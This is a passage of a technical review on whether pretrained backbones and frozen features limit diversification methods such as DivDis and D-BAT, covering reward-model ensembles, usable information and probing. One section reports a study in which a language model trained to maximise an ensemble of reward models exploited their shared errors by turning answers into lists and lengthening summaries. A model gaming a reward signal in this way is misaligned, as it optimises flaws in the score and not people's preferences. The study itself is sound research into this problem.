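| MAE (ViT) | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
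| ResNet-50 from scratch | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Supervised ViT | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| SimCLRv2 (ResNet-50) | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
| SwAV (ResNet-50) | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| DINO (ViT) | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ViT from scratch | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

DivDis's worst-group accuracy ranged from 11.2% to 70.5% across the pretrained backbones. This range is wider than the gap Lee and colleagues reported between a plain ensemble and DivDis, so the choice of backbone mattered at least as much as the method. Only the supervised ResNet-50 took DivDis above the 50% expected from random guessing. The order in the middle of the table is uncertain because each figure is an average of only three runs, and some runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points for DivDis with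 MoCo-v2 and 16.9 with SwAV.

No backbone was best throughout. The supervised ViT was far ahead on Office-Home, but DivDis reached only 22.7% with it on Waterbirds-CC. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to which backbone would do best, since MAE had the highest after fine-tuning but was never the best choice here. An experimenter would therefore have to compare several backbones on labelled images where the bird and the background conflict, but diversification is meant for cases where such images are scarce.

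On Office-Home, the backbone explains nearly all the variation. D-BAT's second model never beat plain training from the same backbone by more than about six points, and DivDis did worse than plain training on seven of the ten backbones.

### Low scores and missing features

ImageNet's labels distinguish dozens of bird species, so a network that predicts them needs features for bills, feet and plumage. This may help explain the supervised ResNet-50's lead, but the labels alone don't account for it, because DivDis did much worse with the supervised ViT, which learned from the same labels.

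The other columns show that this was at least partly a failure of training. Plain training from the supervised ViT reached 33.1% in the worst group, and D-BAT's second model reached 57.2%, so better rules than the one DivDis found could be learned from those weights. The failure is even clearer with DINO on Office-Home, where plain training reached 55.5% and DivDis only 10.3%. DivDis failed at a task that the network could learn. One possible cause is that Benoit and colleagues tuned the strength of the disagreement term for each backbone but used the same optimiser and learning rate for all of them.

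Results from plain training don't predict which backbones will benefit from diversification, either. MoCo-v2 gave the best plain result on Waterbirds-CC, and D-BAT improved on it by only half a point. MAE started at 11.9%, and D-BAT raised it to 55.5%. With plain training, the MAE model mostly learned the background, but a second model trained to avoid the first one's rule could learn a good deal about the bird.

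### Differences from the DivDis paper

Lee and colleagues reported 82.4% for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, while Benoit and colleagues got 70.5% with the same type of backbone. The drop might be due to two changes they made. They used the standard public copy of Waterbirds, and they switched off data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images that DivDis uses by default, to make the comparison with D-BAT fair. The oracle can't explain the drop, since it never chooses a worse head than a handful of labels would.

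Plain training differs in the opposite direction, with 7.0% in the DivDis paper and 30.1% here. Diversification therefore added about 75 points in the DivDis paper and 40 here. A difference between the two copies of the dataset could explain this, but nobody has isolated the cause.

### The backbone could change

These experiments almost certainly did not freeze the backbone. Benoit and colleagues ran the published code for both methods, and the DivDis algorithm updates every parameter. They also describe a pretrained run as "starting from" ImageNet weights, and they included networks with random weights, which would be an odd choice if only the heads were trained.

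The table therefore measures how much the pretrained weights influence further training, and does not set a strict limit on what heads can express. A network trained from MoCo-v2's weights could in principle have developed any feature that the supervised ResNet-50 had, since the two have the same architecture, but it did not do so in 100 passes through the training data. If pretraining has this much influence on a network that is free to change, it is likely to matter for frozen features too. The ranking of pretrained models could still be different with frozen features, because training on completely correlated data can also weaken a useful feature that freezing would have preserved. Measuring the limit on heads would require the same comparison with frozen backbones.

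### More hypotheses from the same backbone

If neither of two heads learns the intended concept, a third might. Benoit and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of hypotheses from two to five, using the second-best backbone for each method and dataset.

| Method, dataset and backbone | Best of two | Best of five | Best backbone, two hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, Waterbirds-CC, supervised ViT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
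| DivDis, Waterbirds-CC, MoCo-v2 | 49.4% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| D-BAT, Office-Home, MAE | 61.9% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| DivDis, Office-Home, supervised ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

D-BAT trains its models in sequence, so extra models can't lower its best score. On Waterbirds-CC, the third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%, well below the second. DivDis trains all its heads together, so adding a head changes the others and can lower the best score. That score fell considerably with as many as 64 heads.

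This result would be expected if the backbone made the bird rule hard to reach, because extra heads would only find more rules that the backbone favours. But Benoit and colleagues suspect a different problem with large sets of heads. DivDis averages its disagreement term over all pairs of heads, and with more than about eight heads, training no longer seems to reduce that term properly. Adding heads did not compensate for a poor starting point in this experiment, but that doesn't show that no head could have.

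### With and without pretraining

Another experiment compared a ResNet-50 with supervised pretraining to one with random weights. It also used an agreement score to measure what sort of rule each method had found. To score a rule, the experimenter labels images by that rule, trains two new networks on them from different random weights, and counts how often the two agree on other images. The score is high for rules that networks learn easily and low for arbitrary labels.

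| Rule on Waterbirds | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random labels | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT without pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT with pretraining | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis without pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| DivDis with pretraining | 0.86 | 81.3% |

All four learned rules had high agreement scores, so none of the networks was labelling the unlabelled images haphazardly. The useless sets of rules that Benoit and colleagues constructed from a Hadamard code did not arise here. Without pretraining, the methods found rules that networks learn easily but had little to do with birds. On CIFAR-10, three kinds of unpretrained network also learned orderly rules but were right only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

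Pretraining raised accuracy by 34 points for D-BAT and 52 for DivDis. The 81.3% for DivDis is close to the figure in the original DivDis paper and well above the 70.5% in the comparison of ten backbones. Benoit and colleagues don't explain the gap between their two results. They call the dataset in this experiment Waterbirds, not Waterbirds-CC, so the training images may have included the 5% in which bird and background conflict. That would have made the task easier for DivDis, but D-BAT's second model did worse in this experiment than in the larger comparison.

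### Unlabelled data can reverse the ranking

The best network also depends on the unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues showed this with a task that divides CIFAR-10's ten categories into two groups of five. They found one spurious rule that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and another that a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, tends to learn. Both rules always gave the correct label in the training set, so D-BAT's first model learned whichever one suited its architecture.

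In the first version of the unlabelled set, the rule the fully connected network tends to learn was wrong on every image, while the rule the ResNet-18 tends to learn was right on half. D-BAT's second model has to disagree with the first, so disagreeing led the fully connected network to the correct answer. It reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for the ResNet-18. Swapping the two rules' roles lowered the fully connected network's accuracy to 55.4% and raised the ResNet-18's to 77.0%.

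Neither network was pretrained, but the mechanism also applies to pretrained backbones. Pretraining influences what D-BAT's first model learns, which in turn affects what the second learns. A backbone may score well with one unlabelled set and fail with another, even though its features are the same.

### Reward models that share a starting point

Research on language models offers a second test of what a shared starting point does to a set of learned rules. A reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and gives the answer a score r(x, y). Developers train it on pairs of answers for which people have said which they prefer, and then use the score to select or train better answers. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

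1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

A linear head on a frozen language model computes the score r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) + b, where φ(x, y) is the model's features. The difference between the scores of y₁ and y₂ is w·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)), so the head is a linear classifier on the difference between their features.

Researchers often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning that the score may be wrong. DivDis similarly selects the images its heads disagree on most for labeling. But reward-model ensembles usually have no loss term that encourages disagreement, so any disagreement comes from random differences in training.

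Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built such ensembles from a single pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. The ensembles predicted which of two summaries people preferred. Each member began as a copy of the pretrained model with a randomly initialised final layer, and training then updated the whole network. To add variety, each member trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

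Gleave and Irving tried two rules for choosing which examples to label based on disagreement within an ensemble, and neither significantly outperformed random selection. Each rule could select up to 4,096 comparisons for labeling, each time taking the one that seemed most informative out of 16.

The selection rules could have caused that failure, so they also tested the disagreement directly. They trained one model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, so the exact error on every example was known. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, where 1 means the two rank the examples identically. Larger ensembles and larger models improved the correlation only modestly.

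Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They saw a trade-off, because a model has to stay close to its pretrained weights to learn from few labels, but models that stay close to the same weights resemble one another. They did not test this by training ensembles from several pretrained models.

### Changing the pretraining seed

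In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The five versions differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text they read from a common web corpus. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

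On held-out comparisons from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on answers from an assistant, with standard deviations below one point. To see whether the models had learned the same preferences, Eisenstein and colleagues had each one choose the best of several new outputs and counted how often two models agreed. The table gives the results for choices among 16 outputs, where chance agreement is about 6%.

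| Task and model size | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more often in every row, as Gleave and Irving had predicted. The difference was smaller at 3 billion parameters, mainly because models from the same pretraining run agreed less. Even with the same pretraining, two of the largest models chose different outputs more than 40% of the time.

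Models with the same pretraining also shared overestimates, so their scores were a less independent check on each other. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Scores from models with the same pretraining rose about 89% as much, and scores from models with different pretraining about 76% as much.

Averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs gave better results than averaging five from one run. With 64 candidate summaries, the one chosen by the ensemble from different runs beat an ordinary summary 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble from one run and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Ratings by a separate language model also favoured the ensemble from different runs on summaries,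 but showed no significant difference between the two ensembles on assistant answers.

Reward models trained from different seeds still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to maximise the score of an ensemble of five reward models, about half of the assistant's answers became lists. Three of the five had the same effect when used alone. In the training data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so people's choices showed no direct preference for them. In the summary task, the outputs doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. A third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, whichever reward model was used.

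The researchers' explanation is that the language model moved far from the training examples, to a region where all the reward models extrapolated in the same way. Their design can't show why the reward models did so. A new seed changes the weights and the text sample, but the type of text, the architecture, the training objective and the preference labels stay the same. An error common to all five versions could come from any of these shared factors. Changing the seed also covers only a small part of what can vary in pretraining, whereas Benoit and colleagues compared backbones with different architectures and objectives.

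### One hundred BERTs

The strongest evidence against the idea that a common starting point fixes the outcome predates both studies. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained model, Google's language model BERT, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random weights of the new final layer and the order of the training examples.

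On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tried pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. For example, "the judge thanked the actor" doesn't imply that the actor thanked the judge. When the subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

A model can do well on the ordinary sentences by checking whether two sentences share most of their words. This shortcut gives the wrong answer when only the word order changes. Some of the BERTs seem to have relied on it completely, while others used word order to some extent. They all started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same labels, but by chance they learned quite different rules.

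That result is compatible with a strong influence from pretraining. Even the best of the 100 models got a third of the reversed sentences wrong, so the models varied a great deal by chance, but none reliably learned the intended rule. All of BERT's layers could also change during training, whereas with a frozen backbone and a linear head, the random seed matters far less because the cross-entropy loss is convex. If the labels are too noisy for the head to fit perfectly, there is essentially one best head, and enough training will reach it from any starting weights.

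### Pretraining as a source of variety

Basil Mustafa and colleagues at Google reached a similar conclusion to Eisenstein and colleagues, but with image classifiers and by changing much more than the seed. In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020), they studied how to build a varied ensemble when a new task has few labels. They found that differences in pretraining were an effective source of variety, and they proposed a way to choose from a large collection of pretrained networks.

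Their method first scores each network quickly, without training it, by predicting each image's label from the images with the most similar features. The score is the proportion of correct predictions. The method then fine-tunes the highest-scoring networks and adds them to an ensemble one at a time, keeping those that most improve its predictions on validation data. It worked across 19 tasks and could select from more than 2,000 networks. The ensembles were also more robust than earlier ones on altered versions of ImageNet.

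The quick test measures how well a network's fixed features suit a set of labels, which is close to measuring whether a head could use them. It would be misleading if the background were completely correlated with the labels, because a backbone whose features describe only the background could get the highest score. Mustafa and co-workers were also interested in the accuracy of the ensemble's combined prediction, which can improve on average even if no member follows the intended rule. Diversification needs a member that does.

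### Ten heads on a frozen language model

More recent work on reward models has moved closer to the frozen case, because keeping many copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) put ten linear heads on Gemma-2B-IT, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Each head has 2,048 weights, so the ensemble has 20,480 trainable weights. The whole ensemble takes up about 9 gigabytes, compared with about 90 for ten separate models.

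Banerjee and colleagues first trained the whole model with one head on about 50,000 preference comparisons. They then added nine more heads, froze everything else and trained all ten heads on the same data. The new heads therefore received features already adapted to the first head's task. This order would be risky for diversification, because training with the first head might have adapted the features to a spurious rule.

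The ten heads gave noticeably different scores to the same answer. Across four sets of test prompts, the variance between heads averaged more than 4. Banerjee and colleagues also found that the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer varied from head to head, so the heads did not differ only by a constant, which would have made them all rank answers identically. The researchers concluded that the disagreement reflected real differences in what the heads had learned.

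The published settings suggest that much of the disagreement among the nine added heads may instead have been left over from their random starting weights. Training used AdamW, which typically changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The learning rate declined from 0.00001 over 2,060 steps, so a weight could move by only about 0.01 in total. This explanation assumes that the heads used a common default for a layer of this size, which draws starting weights from the range −0.022 to 0.022. Random heads would also pass the check for constant differences, because the gaps between their answers vary too.

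Longer training would probably have made the ten heads converge, because with 50,000 noisy comparisons and only 2,048 weights per head, there is essentially one best head. Lasting disagreement between linear heads on a frozen backbone must come from another source, such as different training data or a loss that rewards disagreement.

Banerjee and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the variance is useful. They used the ensemble to train GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times in the standard way and 80 times with a stronger penalty for changing its behaviour where the heads disagreed. They then scored the trained models with another reward model, based on a larger language model. Of the models trained the standard way, 29% scored worse than the original, compared with 5% of those trained with the variance-based penalty. The average scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable.

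The lower risk could mean that the heads disagree where their scores are wrong. It could also come from a stronger penalty overall, since the penalty is multiplied by a variance that averages more than 4. A stronger penalty makes the model change less, which would explain why the results were less variable. A comparison with a uniformly stronger penalty would distinguish the two explanations.

### Does disagreement track error?

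*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models, including ensembles of small heads on a pretrained language model. Each method gives every answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which for an ensemble is the standard deviation of the heads' scores. These define an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is adjustable. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers being compared don't overlap.

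With this definition, disagreement that tracks error looks different from disagreement that is only variation. Suppose a reward model gets 70% of comparisons right and is confident about 40% of them. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, 28% of all comparisons will be confident and right, and 12% confident and wrong. If the confidence is informative, the split might be 35% and 5%. *RewardUQ* combines such figures in a ranking score:

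confident and right / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − confident and wrong / ((1 − A) + 0.2A),

where A is the overall accuracy. The uninformative model scores about 0.10 and the informative one about 0.35, even though they are equally accurate and equally often confident.

In the comparison, the language model's size and its initialisation, meaning the choice of starting model, mattered most. Models already tuned for reward modelling were better starting points than general-purpose ones. Most earlier studies had used general-purpose models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that a different choice could have improved their results. Similarly, in the image experiments by Benoit and colleagues, the starting network had more influence than the number of hypotheses. Part of the reward-tuned models' advantage may come from the additional preference data they were trained on.

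The training loss in *RewardUQ* also keeps the heads in an ensemble from all converging on the same answer, by penalizing each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. The heads still agree where the labels provide clear evidence, because that evidence outweighs the penalty, but they keep their original differences where the labels provide little. Disagreement left over from the random starting weights can therefore indicate where evidence is lacking, provided that training has run long enough to remove it elsewhere.

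Disagreement among heads can only detect what the backbone represents. If a backbone represents only the ground, each head gives a camel on grass the same score as a cow on grass. If the training images contained many cows on grass, the heads will agree that the camel is a cow as firmly as they agree about the actual cows. When a frozen backbone lacks the intended concept, we therefore can't distinguish the heads' agreement from well-founded confidence.

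## What if the concept is present but not linearly decodable?

A frozen backbone can hold all the information needed to identify the animal in a form that no linear head can use. In the toy example, this happened when the two features were the ground g and the product a·g. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of how much information a given kind of head can use from a set of features, as distinct from how much the features contain.

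### Usable information

Mutual information, the standard measure of information, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. By that measure, an encrypted message is as informative about the sender's plans as the plain text, because such an observer could decrypt it. A real reader without the key learns almost nothing from it.

Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of predictors that the observer may use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it achieves without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

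I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The V-information from X to Y equals their mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. For a frozen backbone, X is the features, Y is the concept and V is the set of allowed heads.

Suppose the four combinations of animal and ground are equally common. Without the features, the best prediction is a 50% chance of each animal, which gives a log loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A head with a hidden layer can multiply g by a·g to recover the animal exactly, so its usable information is 0.69. A linear head's usable information is zero. If we multiply the head's total for each combination by the correct label, +1 or −1, a positive result means a right answer. The four results add up to zero for any weights, so right answers on some combinations are always offset by wrong answers on others. Because errors raise log loss more than equally confident right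 answers lower it, the best linear head predicts 50% every time.

A linear head can reach 75% accuracy here but provides no usable information, because its error on the one combination it gets wrong is as large as its margins on the other three combined.

Adding a layer that multiplies the two features would raise the linear head's usable information from zero to 0.69, even though the product contains no new information. Xu and colleagues point out that computation can create usable information but can never increase mutual information. Pretraining likewise makes information in the pixels usable, although the pixels already contain everything that the backbone's features do. So knowing that a backbone "contains" a concept isn't very informative unless we also know what kind of head can extract it.

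*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses a conditional version of usable information, which measures how much the features help a given kind of predictor that already has another variable as input. For Waterbirds, it would measure what the features add about the bird beyond what the background provides. If bird and background are perfectly correlated in the training images, this value is zero for every backbone, because the background already determines the label.

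### Masked autoencoders and attention heads

MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden image patches (He et al., 2022), is the best-known case of a gap between the information present in features and the information a linear head can decode. A linear head on a mid-sized MAE network gets 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.3% for a DINO network of the same size. Fine-tuning the whole network raises MAE to 83.6% and DINO to 82.8%.

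Fine-tuning may have created the information, so the fine-tuned score doesn't prove that the frozen features contained it. Testing whether they did requires a more flexible head on the same frozen network. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares linear heads with more flexible ones across many pretraining methods.

A vision transformer produces one feature vector, or token, for each patch of the image. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches has 196 patches. Most networks also produce a class token, an extra vector meant to describe the whole image, and a standard linear probe uses only that token. An attention head learns which patches to use. It scores each patch vector xₙ by its dot product with a learned query vector u, turns the scores u·xₙ into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the patch vectors.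 The version in the table has 32 queries, each of which contributes part of the final vector, and an ordinary linear classifier is applied to that vector.

| Pretraining method | What the network learned to do | Nearest neighbours | Linear head | Attention head | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (ViT-B) | Fill in hidden patches | 46.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| SimMIM (ViT-B) | Fill in hidden patches | 15.1% | 51.5% | 65.1% | 83.8% |
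| DiT (ViT-like, XL) | Remove noise from images | 8.3% | 32.7% | 57.0% | – |
| DINO (ViT-B) | Match a copy of itself | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | Match images with captions | 77.2% | 82.3% | 83.4% | – |
| DINOv3 (ViT-L) | Match a copy of itself, for whole images and patches | 85.3% | 86.6% | 87.1% | – |

The nearest-neighbour column gives the accuracy of predicting each image's label from the images with the most similar features. The fine-tuned figures come from the original publications, which used somewhat different training settings.

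The attention head closes about half of the gap between MAE's linear and fine-tuned scores. The information behind that improvement was already in the frozen features, spread over the patches. The information needed to close the rest of the gap may also be there in a form the attention head can't decode, or fine-tuning may have created it. The attention head adds only half a point for DINO because DINO's training already gathers information about the whole image into one vector.

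The attention head's advantage doesn't come from having more weights. A compact version with about 200,000 weights reached 70.3% on MAE, while the linear head, with nearly four times as many, reached 67.7%. Adding a single query to a linear classifier, which takes only 768 more weights, raised accuracy to nearly 72%.

Part of the linear head's shortfall came from its training. When the researchers averaged the patches and inserted an extra linear layer before the classifier, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. A single linear layer can compute anything that two can, so one that scored 68.0% must have existed, but training didn't find it.

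### Choosing tokens and layers

These results show that the phrase "the features of a backbone" is ambiguous. The same forward pass produces a class token, patch tokens and the outputs of every earlier layer, and a concept can be linearly decodable from one of these but not another.

*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tiny marks on chest X-rays. The researchers added patterns such as dots a few pixels across and small blurred squares, then trained linear heads to distinguish marked images from clean ones. They measured AUC, the probability that a head scores a random marked image above a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was between 0.500 and 0.524 when the heads used the class tokens of five vision transformers, but close to 1 when they used only the patches that overlapped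 the mark.

For the smallest blurs, averaging all the patches worked no better than using the class token. If a mark changes one patch out of 196, it changes the average by only 1/196 as much, which is easily lost among the ordinary differences between X-rays. However, the successful heads had a big advantage because the researchers gave them the mark's location, which an attention head would have to find without help.

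The same class tokens gave AUCs of 0.642 to 0.913 on diseases that affect the image more broadly, so an ordinary disease benchmark would not have revealed the problem. The problem was less extreme for real lesions than for the artificial marks, but small lesions could still be much harder to detect than large ones of the same type, with AUCs up to 0.243 lower.

Pooling can also help one concept and hurt another. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) measures how well a linear probe on DINOv3 recovers the position of each figure in computer-drawn scenes of four people and two smaller animals. Switching from the class token to the average of the patches raised R², the share of variance explained, from 0.87 to 0.91 for the animals but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.77 for the people.

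A concept can also be easier to decode linearly from an earlier layer than from the last one. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained linear probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the features of ELMo, an early language model. Accuracy was 97.2% with the first of ELMo's two main layers and 96.6% with the second. The difference is small, and ELMo is much shallower than today's models. But an experimenter who has already run the backbone can store several layers with little extra computation, and a linear head on two layers together can express everything that a linear head on either one can.

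### What a probe result proves

A probe that identifies waterbirds with 90% accuracy on new, balanced images is itself a head with that accuracy, so such a head exists. This holds only for images like those in the test. A failed probe is weaker evidence that no such head exists, because the failure could come from too few labels, poor training, or the wrong layer or tokens.

Researchers often want to draw the stronger conclusion that the network has learned the concept and the probe merely reads it out. Hewitt and Liang doubted that accuracy alone could support this, because a probe with enough training data might learn the task itself. They proposed comparing accuracy on the real task with accuracy on a control task that has random answers. For parts of speech, they gave every word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can then do well only by recognising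 each word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so memorised tags carry over. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
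| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units added 0.1 points on real tags and more than 21 points on random ones. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't help much, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did. The comparison between ELMo's layers also reversed when measured by selectivity, which for a linear probe was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe memorise.

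That explanation implies that control accuracy depends on the features as well as the probe, which is a problem for the method. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probing method got 74.5% on randomly assigned tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The researchers questioned the assumption that a network's features can't help with a task whose answers are random.

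A good control has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will make that run succeed. Copying works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. The equivalent control for Waterbirds would shuffle the bird labels among images with the same background.

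A probe that memorises is still a usable head for diversification if the same items come up later. For example, a head that has memorised which of 200 bird species live on water will correctly classify new photographs of those species. It will fail on species it hasn't seen, so a probe meant to test for the general concept should be scored on species left out of its training.

### When an untrained network passes the test

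*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. Kutluozen and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, which is that a linear head can recover almost any smooth property of the input if the network has enough features, even if its weights are random.

This doesn't contradict Yehudai and Shamir's theorem about random features, because their target neuron varied extremely steeply in many dimensions, whereas a figure's position varies smoothly with a few quantities.

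Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of representation that would give the same probe accuracy. In a linear world model, the features are mostly a stretched and rotated copy of the quantities that generated the image, such as the positions of the figures. In a kernel machine, a linear head can still recover those quantities, but most of the variation in the features is unrelated to them. For example, if there are ten independent features of equal variance and one of them is the animal, a linear head identifies the animal perfectly, even though that feature accounts for only a tenth of the variance.

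Three diagnostics are meant to tell these pictures apart:

- Reverse predictivity runs the probe backwards. It predicts the features from the known quantities and reports the share of the features' variance explained, which is 0.1 in the ten-feature example. A linear function of r quantities can't explain more variance than the r largest principal components (the directions in which the features vary most), so the result has a known ceiling.
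- Spectral concentration tests whether those leading directions are themselves linear functions of the quantities.
- Out-of-distribution generalization tests whether a probe trained under one condition still works under another. Here the two conditions were the same scenes drawn in two visual styles, one underwater and one in the Wild West.

In a simulation with two known quantities, a linear head could already decode them nearly perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units, but the network's reverse predictivity levelled off at about 0.2. A network trained to report the quantities reached 0.99 when training penalised large weights and 0.78 when it didn't, although a linear head decoded the quantities perfectly in both cases.

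The table gives the results for a mid-sized DINOv3 on the drawn scenes. The first three rows use the class token and the last two use averaged patches.

| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of its ceiling (underwater style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
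| Correlation with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The probe comparison exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, because the fixed penalty on the probe's weights lowered the random network's score more than the pretrained network's. With a tuned penalty, R² for the random network rose to 0.66. That network would probably pass a control task too, since no linear probe could predict randomly shuffled positions in new scenes.

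All six pretrained transformers in the study had higher reverse predictivity on these scenes than random networks of the same design. On photographs of celebrities, two of them reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% for random networks. On two sets of simpler synthetic images, however, pretraining improved the linear probe but lowered reverse predictivity. No network exceeded 53% of its ceiling on any dataset. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained networks lie between the two pictures, with the concepts more prominent than in a random network but far from dominant.

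They argue that high probe accuracy isn't enough to show a linear representation, because random features can also pass the test. Low accuracy doesn't rule one out either, because networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A linear probe can then fail even though the network adds each concept to the features linearly.

This criticism applies to claims about what a network has learned, and much less to claims about whether a head exists. A head on a kernel machine works just as well as one on a linear world model, as long as the images resemble those in the test. The share of variance matters more for training, because a concept confined to low-variance directions needs large weights, which training tends not to produce. The style experiment is the most worrying for diversification, because it shows that a head can be accurate on its test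 images and lose most of that accuracy when the drawing style changes. Even with the probe's output rescaled to suit the new style, R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

### Do similar images share the concept?

The same distinction appears in medical imaging, where hospitals may reuse one frozen network for many diagnoses. In *CANDOR*, Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026) asked whether such networks place images with a disease near one another before anyone trains a head. For each positive image, they drew equal numbers of positive and negative images taken under similar conditions, and compared that image's average similarity to the five nearest images in each set. A positive image is discordant if its average similarity to the nearest negatives is higher than to the nearest positives.

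A network whose features contain no information about the disease has a discordance rate of one half if equal numbers of positives and negatives are drawn. Negatives usually far outnumber positives, so a search through all the images would find closer negatives by chance. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues shuffled the labels, the median rate was 0.498 with equal sets and 0.996 with all the images.

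On chest X-rays, the rate ranged from 0.277 for RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on such images, to 0.463 for a network with random weights. All eleven networks did better than chance, but none separated the images cleanly. For collapsed lung, 18.4% of positive images were discordant under RAD-DINO, while a linear head on the same features had an AUC of 0.826.

The two measures diverged widely on glaucoma. The median discordance rate across ten networks was 0.500, which is what features with no information would give. Linear heads on the trained networks still had AUCs of 0.639 to 0.717, compared with 0.585 for the random network. This is probably because similarity depends on all the features at once, while a head can pick out the few directions that matter. DiT's results on ImageNet fit this explanation, with 8.3% for nearest neighbours and 32.7% for a linear head.

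A linear head can still separate two images with very similar features, but only by a small margin. If two feature vectors of length 1 have similarity s, the distance between them is √(2 − 2s), and the head's weighted sums for the two images can differ by at most that distance times the length of its weight vector. At a similarity of 0.95, the distance is about 0.32, so with weights of length 1 and equal margins, each image can be at most 0.16 from the boundary.

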